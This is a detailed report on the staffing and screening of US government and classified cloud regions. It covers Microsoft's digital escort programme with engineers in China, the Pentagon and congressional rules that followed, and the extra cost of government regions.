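Customer Lockbox also has practical limits. It covers most major Azure services but not all, according to Miller (2026) in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, an analysis for the research firm Directions on Microsoft. Lockbox costs nothing extra, but customers need a Microsoft support plan, so those who buy Azure support from another company may be unable to use it. A global administrator must turn it on for the whole organisation.

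The approver must also hold the right role before Microsoft starts to process the request. Many organisations grant powerful roles only temporarily, to reduce the damage from a stolen account. If the agency's subscription owner has not activated her role in time, she cannot approve that request, so this precaution could delay an urgent repair.

Miller recommends turning Lockbox on for the records it provides, but advises customers to manage their encryption keys carefully first. Well-managed keys can protect the data even if Microsoft's staff gain access to the infrastructure. Some newer designs try to prevent all operators from accessing customer data.

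It is also unclear whether every Azure Government customer can use Lockbox. The Azure Government security guide lists it among the restrictions on Microsoft's staff, but states only that it is available in "all Azure public regions". An agency that wants to rely on Lockbox should first confirm with Microsoft that it is available to them.

### Rules for the customer's own staff

AWS requires its own GovCloud administrators to be US citizens, but a customer's account owner only has to be a US person. A green-card holder at a defence contractor can therefore own a GovCloud account, but AWS would not let her administer the servers it runs on.

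When an organisation signs up, AWS checks whether it is a US entity and whether a US person will manage its credentials. The customer also confirms both points in the contract and declares that it is not subject to export restrictions or barred from government contracts. AWS may ask for documents to verify these statements.

Under the terms that Mission Cloud reproduces, the customer, not AWS, must verify that its users are eligible to see the content it stores in GovCloud. If a contractor gives a login to a foreign colleague, AWS has not broken its staffing rule. AWS also says that it is not the exporter of its customers' data.

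The same problem can arise when a customer hires another company to manage its account. That company's employees may be able to change settings or read files, but the citizen-only rule does not cover them because they are not AWS personnel. The customer has to find out who they are and decide which of them may have access.

Microsoft also requires organisations to prove that they are eligible for Azure Government, which is limited to federal, state and local governments and their partners, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure Government?* Contracts for Microsoft's government services contain similar limits. For example, the customer agreement of NeoSystems (2023), a reseller, defines the Government Community Cloud as a service for the exclusive use of an eligible "Community" or of those acting for it. These terms cover which organisations may use the service, but not which of a customer's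 employees may open a controlled file.

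## How are classified cloud regions staffed?

Cloud regions that hold Secret or Top Secret data have no connection to the public internet, and only US citizens with security clearances administer them. The company that runs a region also needs the government's approval before any of its employees can see classified information. AWS and Microsoft keep cleared teams for this work. Much of the software these teams install and repair comes from engineers who have no clearance and cannot log in to help.

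### Clearing the company

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The eCFR regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the company's employees to wait for this decision, even if they already hold personal clearances from earlier jobs.

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. According to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, DCSA then checks that the company has a legitimate need for classified information to work on a classified contract. The sponsor can make its request while the company is still bidding, so a cloud provider does not have to win the contract first.

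To get a facility clearance, a company must be organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme all need personal clearances. The government can refuse the facility clearance if foreign owners have too much influence over the company, and can end it when the company no longer has classified work.

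A company with a facility clearance can store classified material only if the government separately decides that the company can safeguard it. A cloud provider presumably needs both approvals because its business is storing other people's data.

### Clearing the staff

A cleared company may give an employee classified information only if she has a clearance at the right level, has signed a non-disclosure agreement with the government, and needs the information for her work, a condition called "need to know". An engineer who repairs a Top Secret database may need to see its error messages, but her clearance does not entitle her to read the intelligence reports stored in it.

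Companies may request clearances only for the minimum number of people they need. Federal rules (eCFR) forbid using these requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a provider cannot have extra database engineers cleared in case of an emergency. If a cleared engineer moves to unclassified work but stays with the company, it can later restore her access without a new investigation, provided that she is still eligible, her last investigation is still current and no damaging information about her has emerged.

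The same rules contain a narrow exception for non-citizens with rare and urgently needed skills, who can get limited access to some classified information, but never to Top Secret or intelligence information. The exception probably does not help a cloud provider staff a Secret region for the Pentagon, because DISA admits only citizens at IL6.

Much Top Secret work involves sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that the government restricts to people with a further, specific approval. Some agencies also require a polygraph (lie-detector) test.

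### The regions

AWS says that cleared US citizens support its Top Secret cloud at all hours and that the cloud is completely isolated, both physically and by network. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It added a Secret region in 2017 and later a second Top Secret region. In October 2025 it added a second Secret region, which AWS (2025) said would give western US customers faster service and let them spread their systems across two distant sites.

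Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's Secret cloud, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret*. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* reports that the Top Secret cloud opened with more than 60 services. That cloud's buildings meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, the standard for rooms where people handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Only cleared US citizens operate the Top Secret sites, which are at undisclosed locations in the United States, according to *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a guide from the reseller Carahsoft.

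Google and Oracle also sell disconnected clouds for classified work. Google's can run in a customer's own building with no network connection to Google, and Oracle operates isolated regions for defence and intelligence agencies.

An air-gapped region is still connected to its customers, who reach it through classified government networks or private lines. These customers now include cleared defence contractors as well as government agencies. In 2026, Amazon began letting such contractors run their own classified systems in the AWS Secret cloud. Previously, they generally had to build and maintain the computers themselves.

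### The jobs

Most of the public detail about who works in these regions comes from job advertisements. These show what the companies ask of applicants, which may differ from the qualifications of the people they hire.

Data-centre technicians install racks of servers, connect cables and replace faulty hardware. Amazon's *Data Center Technician* listing for a night-shift post in Maryland describes shifts of more than eight hours that can fall on weekends and holidays. It requires US citizenship and an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a polygraph. Technicians therefore need the same clearance as many of the engineers, even though they may never read a customer's files.

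Engineers also have to work on site. Microsoft's *Software Engineer II*, an early 2025 advertisement for a job in Virginia, specifies "Microsoft on-site only" and the same level of clearance with a polygraph. The engineer takes turns being on call for faults but cannot respond to a night-time alarm from home, because the air-gapped network can't be reached over the internet.

Cleared engineers therefore need secure places to work, and someone has to maintain them. Microsoft has a team that plans and maintains the "Secure Work Areas" for its specialised clouds, and jobs on that team also require a Top Secret clearance and a polygraph. Another Microsoft team, which runs backup and disaster-recovery services, has staff on site at several locations in Virginia and Maryland.

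Not every post requires a polygraph. Microsoft's *Senior Site Reliability Engineering* advertises a Secret-level job on the platform beneath its email service. But some teams cover both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Microsoft's *Site Reliability Engineer II* advertises a job that requires a polygraph, on the team that manages logins for both. An engineer on such a team may need the higher clearance even if she works mostly on the Secret cloud.

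A single clearance may not be enough for every customer. For one job, Amazon requires a Top Secret clearance with a polygraph and expects the engineer to obtain a matching clearance for each agency whose systems they work on.

In many of these advertisements, the clearance requirement is harder to meet than the technical ones. Applicants must already hold a clearance, while the technical requirements for the Microsoft software engineer job are only a relevant degree and two years of programming experience, or the equivalent. Amazon's *Data Center Technician, ADC InfraOps DCO* (2025) offers cleared applicants paid classroom and on-the-job training to update their technical skills.

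As with their unclassified government regions, AWS and Microsoft do not publish how many people do this work.

### How a software update gets in

AWS and Microsoft do not publish a full account of how their own updates reach a classified region. Job advertisements and technical documents describe several steps, and the rest of this example is inference.

Suppose an engineer in Dublin fixes a bug that makes some AWS storage servers run out of memory. She has no clearance and does not need one, because her code is not classified. AWS would normally test the new version and install it in its ordinary regions first.

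The update then has to pass from an unclassified network to a classified one through a "cross-domain solution", equipment that controls what moves between networks at different security levels. One type, described in AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?*, lets data travel in only one direction, often along a single strand of optical fibre. The fibre has a transmitter at the unclassified end and only a receiver at the classified end, so the classified network cannot send anything back along it. Because the sender gets no automatic confirmation that the file arrived intact, the receiving side has to check.

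AWS has its own transfer service, Diode. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), Diode controlled the data flowing into AWS's classified regions, and private companies could use it only to supply the government with data or services. AWS does not say whether its own updates travel through Diode. A dedicated AWS team handles such links. Amazon's job posting *Sr System Development Engineer, AWS Cross Domain Services* is for an engineer to run the services that connect regions with different security requirements.

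DISA uses AWS's cross-domain technology to move its own software between the unclassified IL5 system and the classified IL6 system on which it develops programs. Developers often had to carry files between the two on a CD. They can now use the AWS link instead, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025). Mohseni, who works for DISA, calls the new process faster but gives no transfer times.

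The cleared team takes over once the storage update arrives in the classified region. Amazon's commercial release system cannot reach the servers there, so the region needs its own release tools. Amazon employs a team to maintain the tools that deploy and test software inside its air-gapped regions. The cleared engineers can use these tools to test the new version, install it on a few servers, and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. They also have to keep up with a steady supply of new versions. Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, ADC Route53* lists keeping the release process on par with that of the commercial regions as one of the job's duties. Other cleared engineers install AI services, according to Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*.

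The one-way link prevents the engineer in Dublin from seeing the classified data, but her code still runs on the classified servers. The cleared team can test how the code behaves but is unlikely to read every line.

### Diagnosing faults inside the region

Suppose the update works everywhere else, but storage requests start to fail in the classified region. In an ordinary region, the engineer in Dublin could open the logs, watch the error rate and try a fix, but she cannot log in to this one. The cleared team cannot simply send her the logs or share a screen, because both might contain classified information. Even a routine log can include the name of a customer's file.

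The cleared engineers have to find the cause using the logs and measurements available inside the region. They can check whether the failures began with the update and affect only the updated servers. If both are true, the team can restore the service by reinstalling the previous version before anyone understands what went wrong.

If the failures continue, the cause may be something other than the update, such as a full disk, a failing network link or an expired password that one program uses to contact another. Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* (2025) describes a specialist team, formed in April 2024, that does some of this maintenance in restricted regions, where it replaces such credentials, maintains servers and installs software.

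The new version might also depend on a service that the classified region doesn't have. Classified regions offer fewer services than the ordinary cloud. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*, for example, lists "more than 35". The engineer in Dublin could easily miss this, because her tests would pass in a region that has the service. The cleared team would have to notice that the service is missing and know whether the storage system can work without it.

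Large outages are harder to diagnose because one fault can look like several. If the login service fails, the storage and database services may both start rejecting requests, and each team may at first suspect its own software. In October 2025, Microsoft advertised for a *Senior Lead Incident Manager* to take command of such outages in its air-gapped clouds and coordinate the engineering, support and operations teams. The job also requires a Top Secret clearance and a polygraph.

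A cleared engineer who helped write the software has an advantage in running it, because she can read the code and write a correction herself. The engineer in Microsoft's database post develops features and fixes for products that customers use worldwide and also runs those products in the air-gapped environment. The Amazon post mentioned above seems to divide these roles, since the cleared engineer runs the service and gives the teams that own it "insight into the air-gapped operations". Two advertisements are too few to show that the companies differ in general, and either may use both arrangements.

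How much information the cleared engineers can pass back is not public. Amazon's advertisement for the post with agency-by-agency clearances mentions monitoring "across air-gapped boundaries". This could mean that simple signals about a service's health leave the region, or only that engineers build the same monitoring tools for several isolated regions. The safest thing to send would be a short, unclassified written account, with details such as the version number, a standard error code and the steps that led to the failure. The cleared engineer has to work out which details matter, because her colleague in Dublin cannot search the logs for something she missed.

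## What happens when the screened staff cannot fix a fault?

When the screened staff of a government region cannot fix a fault, the person who knows the system better is often an unscreened engineer abroad, so the cloud provider has to decide how much that engineer may see and do. For nearly a decade, Microsoft let foreign engineers, including some in China, repair Pentagon systems by sending commands to screened Americans, who often did not understand what they were entering. The Pentagon and Congress have restricted the practice since ProPublica exposed it in July 2025.

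### Ways to get help

Suppose a storage service in an IL5 region keeps dropping connections at two in the morning. The screened engineer on duty has restarted it and reinstalled the previous version, but the fault remains.

The screened administrator would normally look first for a specialist who has passed the same checks and knows the storage service well. The specialist can log in and work on the fault, and all information about the system stays within the screened group. But the provider has to employ a specialist for every service and keep one available at night. AWS adopted this escalation path for GovCloud support cases in June 2026. Google told ProPublica in 2025 that it has no digital escort programme and that trained staff who meet the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements support its sensitive systems.

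If no screened specialist is available, the engineer can ask an unscreened expert for advice without showing him the system. For example, a cleared engineer in a classified region can send a colleague in Dublin a written account of the fault. This protects the data well, but each exchange takes time, and the expert cannot spot a clue that she left out. She also has to judge whether his advice is safe, which is easy if he tells her to restart a server but much harder if he sends her a long script.

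View-only access is faster. The engineer shares her screen on a video call with the expert, who can watch but not control anything. He can notice an error message she would not have thought to mention, but he can also see whatever else appears, such as network addresses, security settings or a customer's file. If that file is an export-controlled missile drawing, showing it to a foreign expert could be an unlicensed export.

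The provider can also let the expert write the commands and have a digital escort enter them. The expert never logs in but effectively controls the system as long as the escort does what the expert asks.

Relayed commands can be hard to distinguish from advice because a screened person does the typing in both cases. DISA told ProPublica that experts under escort have no hands-on access and only "offer guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators who perform tasks." An administrator who does not understand a command is only relaying it, so that description fits only if she can evaluate a recommendation and reject a bad one.

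### How Microsoft came to use escorts

When the federal government started FedRAMP in 2011, cloud companies had to explain how they would screen their staff. The Pentagon's restriction on foreign staff was a particular problem for Microsoft, which had large operations in India, China and the European Union. The company asked Indy Crowley, a senior programme manager who knew the rules well, to reassure officials.

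Crowley told ProPublica that he went directly to FedRAMP's leaders and argued that Microsoft's global workforce added little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official to say who had written the code in a product the government bought from another vendor, such as IBM, and the official could not say for certain that only US citizens had worked on it. Crowley argued that the government should not treat the cloud differently.

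This argument has some force, because even in the Top Secret regions, cleared staff install software that uncleared engineers helped to write. But a company can review and test new code before releasing it, and hold it back if something looks wrong. An engineer who repairs a live system may run untested commands on servers that already hold the customer's data.

The Pentagon was the most demanding customer Crowley met. Its officials wanted to know who would be "behind the curtain", and they raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Crowley dismissed the idea because he thought the labour costs would make the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. He said escorts were "the path of least resistance."

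His colleagues disagreed about the plan. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy says Tom Keane, who then ran the Azure platform, liked it because it would let Microsoft expand its government business. The former employee opposed it as too risky and says Keane and Crowley both dismissed the objection. Crowley does not remember the discussion, and Keane did not respond to the reporters. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who says he helped develop the concept, told them escorts allowed Microsoft to "go to market faster".

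Microsoft received FedRAMP authorisation for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data in June 2016 and began using escorts at about the same time. It first worked with contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin to hire them. As its government business grew, Microsoft turned to other subcontractors, mostly staffing companies. The reporters used LinkedIn profiles to identify two of them, Insight Global and ASM Research, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

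The scheme was obscure but not entirely hidden. According to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, a summary of a podcast about the investigation, the reporter found it through a job advertisement, and a researcher working with her searched US patent records for "Microsoft" and "escort". The search found patents related to digital escorts, which named current and former Microsoft employees as inventors.

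### How an escorted repair worked

When a Microsoft cloud product needed technical support, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take the job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Microsoft Teams.

The engineer might briefly describe the task, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to diagnose a problem. The engineer then sent the commands to the escort, who copied and pasted them into the federal cloud after a limited inspection. An escort who suspected something malicious could end the session and file an incident report.

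But the escort first had to recognise that something was wrong. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

Erickson described a more limited purpose for the escorts, which was mainly to make sure that the foreign engineers did not view passwords, customer data or personal information, whether by accident or on purpose. Someone with little technical knowledge can do much of this, because a list of names and Social Security numbers is easy to recognise on a screen. But an escort would need to know the system well to recognise a command that opens a hidden route into the network.

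Better training could not easily have closed this gap. Erickson said that when the underlying cloud services fail, only the people at Microsoft who work on those services know how to fix them. An escort who could reliably check every command would need much of the same knowledge, which would make her close to the screened specialist Microsoft had chosen not to hire.

### Who the escorts were

An Insight Global escort told ProPublica anonymously that the company's team of roughly 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions each month with Microsoft engineers and developers in China. The number of sessions with engineers in other countries is not public.

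In January 2025, Insight Global advertised an escort job with pay starting at $18 an hour and, according to Slashdot, reaching $28. The main requirement was a valid Secret clearance, while specific technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Many escorts were former military personnel, and some had little coding experience. "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers," the anonymous escort said.

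The Pentagon's personnel rules did little to prevent this, because at IL4 and IL5 they largely let Microsoft decide whether an escort was competent. An applicant with a Secret clearance could exceed the background check required for IL4 systems and still be unable to understand the work.

Insight Global says it assesses applicants' technical abilities in interviews and trains those it hires. The escort said the training did not come close to closing the gap. Escorts could not become good at the tasks through practice either, because the tasks varied so widely. An escort might help with a firewall in one session and a software update in the next, and would need to understand both to notice a harmful command.

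Much of this account comes from one worker at one contractor, and conditions may have been better elsewhere. But the job advertisement supports the claim about hiring, and Erickson, who defends the escort system, agrees that an escort could miss a malicious script.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

People involved in the programme raised concerns from the beginning. A project manager on the Lockheed Martin contract told a counterpart at Microsoft that the low pay would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the job, but Microsoft went ahead anyway.

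The Insight Global escort says they warned Microsoft repeatedly over several years, most recently in April 2025, and also told Insight Global's lawyers. The escort was especially worried by the dozens of tickets that workers in China filed each week. Microsoft thanked the escort for raising the matter, and Insight Global promised to consider it. Neither company answered ProPublica's questions about this account.

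In 2024, Tom Schiller, a software developer who had worked briefly for Insight Global, took his concerns to a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress. His complaint reached DISA's inspector general. Schiller says the inspector general's office interviewed him under oath and spoke separately to three other people connected with Insight Global. The office closed the case that August, saying the matter was one for DISA's management, and passed the information on to them.

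Almost a year later, a DISA spokesman told the reporters that he could not find anyone at the agency who knew about digital escorts. DISA then confirmed that it used them in some unclassified systems. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer during the Biden administration, had not heard of them either and said, "I probably should have known about this."

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

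Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escorts in its system security plans. ProPublica obtained the plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA on 28 February 2025. The relevant paragraphs appear about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, under the heading "Escorted Access".

In those paragraphs, Microsoft distinguished between staff who had passed the background screening for Azure Government and staff who had not. It explained that a screened operator escorts unscreened staff who request access. But Microsoft did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China anywhere in the plan, or say that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

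A DISA official could easily have misunderstood the phrase "non-screened personnel", which could mean a new employee in Seattle still waiting for a background check or an engineer in Shanghai who could never pass one. The risks are very different, and the Pentagon's rules barred the engineer because he was a foreign person. Microsoft has said it used similar wording for years.

DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Sherman blamed the oversight partly on the government, calling it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor", but also said Microsoft should admit it was wrong.

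The outside assessor did not prevent the omission. Microsoft hired Kratos, an accredited assessment firm, to guide it through its first authorisations and carry out annual assessments. Microsoft says it showed the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew the unscreened staff could be foreign. A former Microsoft employee who worked with Kratos claimed that Microsoft was paying for the result it wanted. Kratos "vehemently denies" this.

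### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft mainly argues that its foreign engineers had no direct access to government systems or customer data. Escorts with the appropriate clearances did the work, and Microsoft says it trained them to protect sensitive data, prevent harm and use the specific commands involved. According to Nair, the escorts completed this training before working on a live system.

Microsoft also relied on controls other than the escorts. Audit logs recorded activity on the systems and could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem. Automated reviews checked code for new vulnerabilities. In an internal review called Lockbox, an employee in the United States checked whether a request was safe. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica how this review worked. Nair considers the remaining risk "minimal", and Erickson thinks a malicious engineer could have disrupted only a limited range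 of systems.

These controls make an attack harder to carry out and easier to trace, but some of them take effect too late. The Insight Global escort was sure that if an engineer installed an update that let an outsider into the network, someone would catch it, but was not sure they would catch it before any damage was done. Logs are also of limited use against espionage. If an engineer reads a server's security settings during a session and writes them down afterwards, the log may show only an ordinary repair.

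The Lockbox review would have made up for much of the escort's lack of skill if a Microsoft engineer who knew the service read every command before the escort entered it. If the reviewer approved only a brief description of the task, the engineer in China could still have sent commands that didn't match it during the session. Microsoft has not published enough detail to show which is closer to its practice.

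Microsoft's critics also consider China a special case. Erickson saw no reason to trust colleagues less because of where they lived. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told the reporters that Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Even an honest engineer could therefore become a risk. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said that as an intelligence operative he would have seen the arrangement as a route to "extremely valuable access".

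Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used an escort to attack a government system or steal data. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department through Microsoft's cloud, but the federal board that investigated did not mention escorts in its report. Coker and Sherman, who served on the board, do not remember discussing them. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence that the system was safe, because the board was apparently not looking for an attack of this kind, and the people closest to the sessions doubted that they could recognise one.

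### Older guidance on escorts

The federal government used escorts long before Microsoft did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for federal agencies, published guidance for repairs inside restricted buildings. Under that guidance, as quoted by ProPublica, maintenance workers who are not US citizens or lack the necessary clearances need escorts who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified".

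Microsoft's escorts met the first of these conditions more clearly than the last. The institute's guidance also had a different purpose, which was to deny the visiting worker "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information. An escort in a server room can do this by covering a monitor or standing between the visitor and a keyboard. In a digital session, the foreign engineer often has to know what is happening on the system to repair it, so the escort cannot keep everything from him.

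### Microsoft withdraws its engineers in China

The story appeared on a Tuesday, and by that Friday Microsoft had announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to Slashdot. That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems".

Microsoft's commitment covered only engineers in China. ProPublica reported the following month that engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere also worked on the Pentagon's cloud. Microsoft had declined to say who would replace the engineers in China or whether it would continue to use escorts.

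Besides its work for the Pentagon, Microsoft had used escorted engineers in China to maintain the Government Community Cloud for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has used this cloud for its investigations and lawsuits. After ProPublica asked about the practice, Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" for these customers, but did not describe them.

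When the reporters asked Microsoft's competitors about their staff, AWS said it does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said it uses no Chinese support for federal customers. Neither statement rules out using escorted engineers from other countries.

### The Pentagon's letter, inquiry and audit

Hegseth ordered a review soon after the first story. In August 2025, his office told ProPublica that the review was complete and had identified "a series of possible actions", but the office would not describe them.

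The office also took a softer position than Hegseth had taken on X. It said that foreign engineers under escort "may be deemed an acceptable risk" for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. They would have view-only access, which would still let them see parts of a system even though DISA's personnel rules barred foreign persons from systems at IL4 and IL5.

The following week, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust". ProPublica notes that such a letter is less serious than a cure notice, which can lead the government to end a contract if the company does not fix the problem. The Pentagon did not publish the letter.

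Hegseth opened a second inquiry, into whether Microsoft's employees in China had compromised national security, including whether they had put anything in the code that the Pentagon didn't know about. He also required a new third-party audit of the escort programme but did not say who would conduct it. In December 2025, ProPublica asked the Pentagon about the progress of both and got no response.

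An investigator would struggle to answer these questions from logs alone. If the logs show only which escort entered a command, the investigator has to match them with tickets and Teams sessions to find out who wrote it. The investigator then has to work out what each command did, sometimes years later and on systems that Microsoft has since changed.

### The September 2025 rules

In September 2025, the Pentagon added rules on escorts to its Security Requirements Guide. According to ProPublica, the rules allowed only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems, which excluded Microsoft's engineers in China. An engineer in India could presumably still work on them under escort.

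The Pentagon also required each escort to be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology" she was giving access to. This is stricter than requiring general technical skill, since an escort who understands firewalls would not necessarily qualify for a session on a database. A provider would have to match each session with an escort who knows that technology, and could no longer easily send every ticket to a single pool of generalists.

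Providers also had to keep detailed logs that identified the escort and the escorted engineer, including the engineer's country of origin, and recorded the commands they executed and the settings they changed. These logs should make a later investigation much easier, but they do not prevent the escort from entering a harmful command.

The quoted rules do not specify how much an escort must know to count as technically qualified. A provider could claim that a short database course is enough, while an assessor might expect years of experience. In that case, the provider would need many more skilled Americans and would lose much of the saving that made escorts attractive. Microsoft said it was committed to meeting the new requirements.

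### The ban in the defence act

Congress went further in December 2025. Section 1692 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law on defence policy, restricts both direct and indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud by people with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide for government contractors, adds that the ban applies even if a US citizen supervises the person, so a better-qualified escort would not make the access permissible.

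Accounts of the act disagree about whom it bars. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain countries, but GovWin describes a ban on those countries' citizens. ProPublica refers both to people "based in" the countries and to people "from" them.

A Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle is a US person, so she can qualify for a job at IL5 under DISA's rules. The act would exclude her if the test is citizenship but not if it is location. It would exclude an American engineer who works in Shanghai only if the test is location.

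The House's version of the ban used citizenship as the test. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* gives the ban's title as a prohibition on access by "Individuals Who are Not Citizens of the United States or Allied Countries". In the final act, the title refers only to "Certain Individuals". Congress may have changed the test too, in which case GovWin's later summary may have kept the old wording by mistake. But the new title does not prove that the test changed, so a provider would have to check the text of section 1692 before deciding whether the engineer in Seattle can keep her job.

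The ban may also prevent an expert from giving advice even without access to the system, because according to GovWin it extends to receiving information. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), the House amendment on which Congress worked, listed system configurations, network architecture, security controls, performance metrics and access logs among the covered information. If the final act is equally broad, a screened engineer could not send an expert in Shanghai even a written description of how a faulty Pentagon server is set up.

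The act also requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts for violations, according to GovWin. The defence secretary had to brief the congressional defence committees on the changes by 1 June 2026 and must then do so every year for three years. The annual briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls work, ProPublica reported. Congress can use them to ask the direct questions about foreign staff that DISA apparently did not ask when it approved Microsoft's plan.

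### Whether Release 7 ends digital escorting

Release 7 of the Security Requirements Guide, dated 30 June 2026, may have closed the option the Pentagon left open in September 2025. InfusionPoints reads it as allowing escorts only for physical access, such as a cleaner's visit to the data centre.

On this interpretation, a provider cannot use an escort to let an ineligible engineer help. InfusionPoints says that anyone who connects remotely, executes commands, views protected information or provides technical support must meet the personnel requirements, including a Tier 3 investigation. This would rule out both view-only access for an engineer in India and commands relayed through an escort. A plan to meet the requirements later would not help if the engineer is a foreign person, because an investigation cannot change that status.

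There is reason for caution about InfusionPoints' account, because it neither quotes DISA's wording on escorts nor mentions the September 2025 rules. DISA may have tightened the rules for physical escorts while leaving a separate provision for digital ones. It would also be a quick reversal for the Pentagon to specify the qualifications of digital escorts in September 2025 and abolish them by June 2026.

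Release 7 is also unclear about experts who only give advice. "Technical support" could include a foreign engineer who answers a general question about the storage service without learning anything about the government's system. But he would have no meaningful electronic access, which is the test InfusionPoints applies. He could probably still help the night-shift engineer, as long as she can describe the fault without revealing protected information and understands his answer well enough to act on it herself.

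## What does a separate screened workforce cost?

Renting a server in a US government region costs roughly 10 to 30% more than renting one in the same provider's cheapest region. The provider has to employ enough screened specialists to cover nights and holidays, and may wait more than six months for a new one to get a clearance. Customers also get fewer products, some of them late. Neither AWS nor Microsoft publishes what its screened staff cost, so outsiders can only estimate the total.

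### What customers pay

An AI model is a good product for comparing prices because customers get the same model in government and ordinary regions. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, an undated list that includes models from 2026, gives per-token prices for Claude Opus 4.6 on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. Tokens are the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. GovCloud customers pay 9% more than customers who keep their requests within an ordinary region or one part of the world, and 20% more than customers who let AWS process requests anywhere.

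The price gap for servers is less certain. Cloud Mercato's *m5.xlarge by Amazon Web Services* lists a common mid-sized server at $0.24 an hour in GovCloud. Another price tracker, ec2db, lists the same server at $0.192 in northern Virginia, which makes GovCloud 25% more expensive. But ec2db's GovCloud price is $0.298, 55% more than in Virginia, so at least one of the trackers is probably wrong or out of date.

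Averages over many servers are more useful. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* compares prices for a common set of servers across AWS's 36 regions and puts the western GovCloud region 10% above the cheapest. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the eastern region 17.8% above the cheapest. CloudPrice's *usgovarizona · US · US Gov AZ* puts Azure Government's Arizona region 31% above the cheapest of 58 Azure regions.

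| Product | Ordinary cloud | Government region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on AWS, per million tokens read / written | $5.50 / $27.50 | $6 / $30 | 9% |
| AWS m5.xlarge server, per hour | $0.192 in northern Virginia | $0.24, or $0.298 on another tracker | 25% or 55% |
| Set of AWS servers, average per hour | About $0.241 in the cheapest region | $0.265 in the west, $0.284 in the east | 10% and 18% |
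| Set of Azure servers, average per hour | About $1.16 in the cheapest region | $1.52 in Arizona | 31% |

These list prices are undated, so a customer should check them with the provider before budgeting. The dollar figures for AWS and Azure are not comparable because they cover different sets of servers.

The nationality rule accounts for only part of these gaps. AWS applies the same citizen-only rule in both GovCloud regions, yet servers in the east cost 7% more than those in the west, so that difference must have another cause, such as local costs or the number of customers sharing the region. A government region also needs its own authentication system and extra audits, which would cost money even if foreign engineers could work there.

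Comparing GovCloud with the cheapest region also makes it look more expensive than it is. AWS charges more for the same set of servers in more than half of its regions than in the western GovCloud region. Discounts can affect the price more than the choice of region does. Cloud Mercato lists the m5.xlarge in GovCloud at $0.166 an hour for customers who commit to a year, less than the ordinary hourly price in Virginia.

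### The pay premium for cleared engineers

The provider may have to pay screened engineers more because fewer people can apply for the jobs. The best public evidence is *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. It is based on 11,533 usable responses to an online survey in late 2025. People with a Secret clearance from the Pentagon earned $107,439 on average. Those with Top Secret earned $126,839, and those who also had SCI access earned $139,261. Respondents who had passed a polygraph earned nearly $30,000 more than those without one.

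Some of this difference comes from the type of work and its location. Software specialists averaged $155,223 and IT support staff $104,040, a wider gap than the one between staff with Secret clearances and those with Top Secret clearances and SCI access. Pay was about $20,000 higher in Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia, where many of the classified cloud jobs are, than in the rest of the country.

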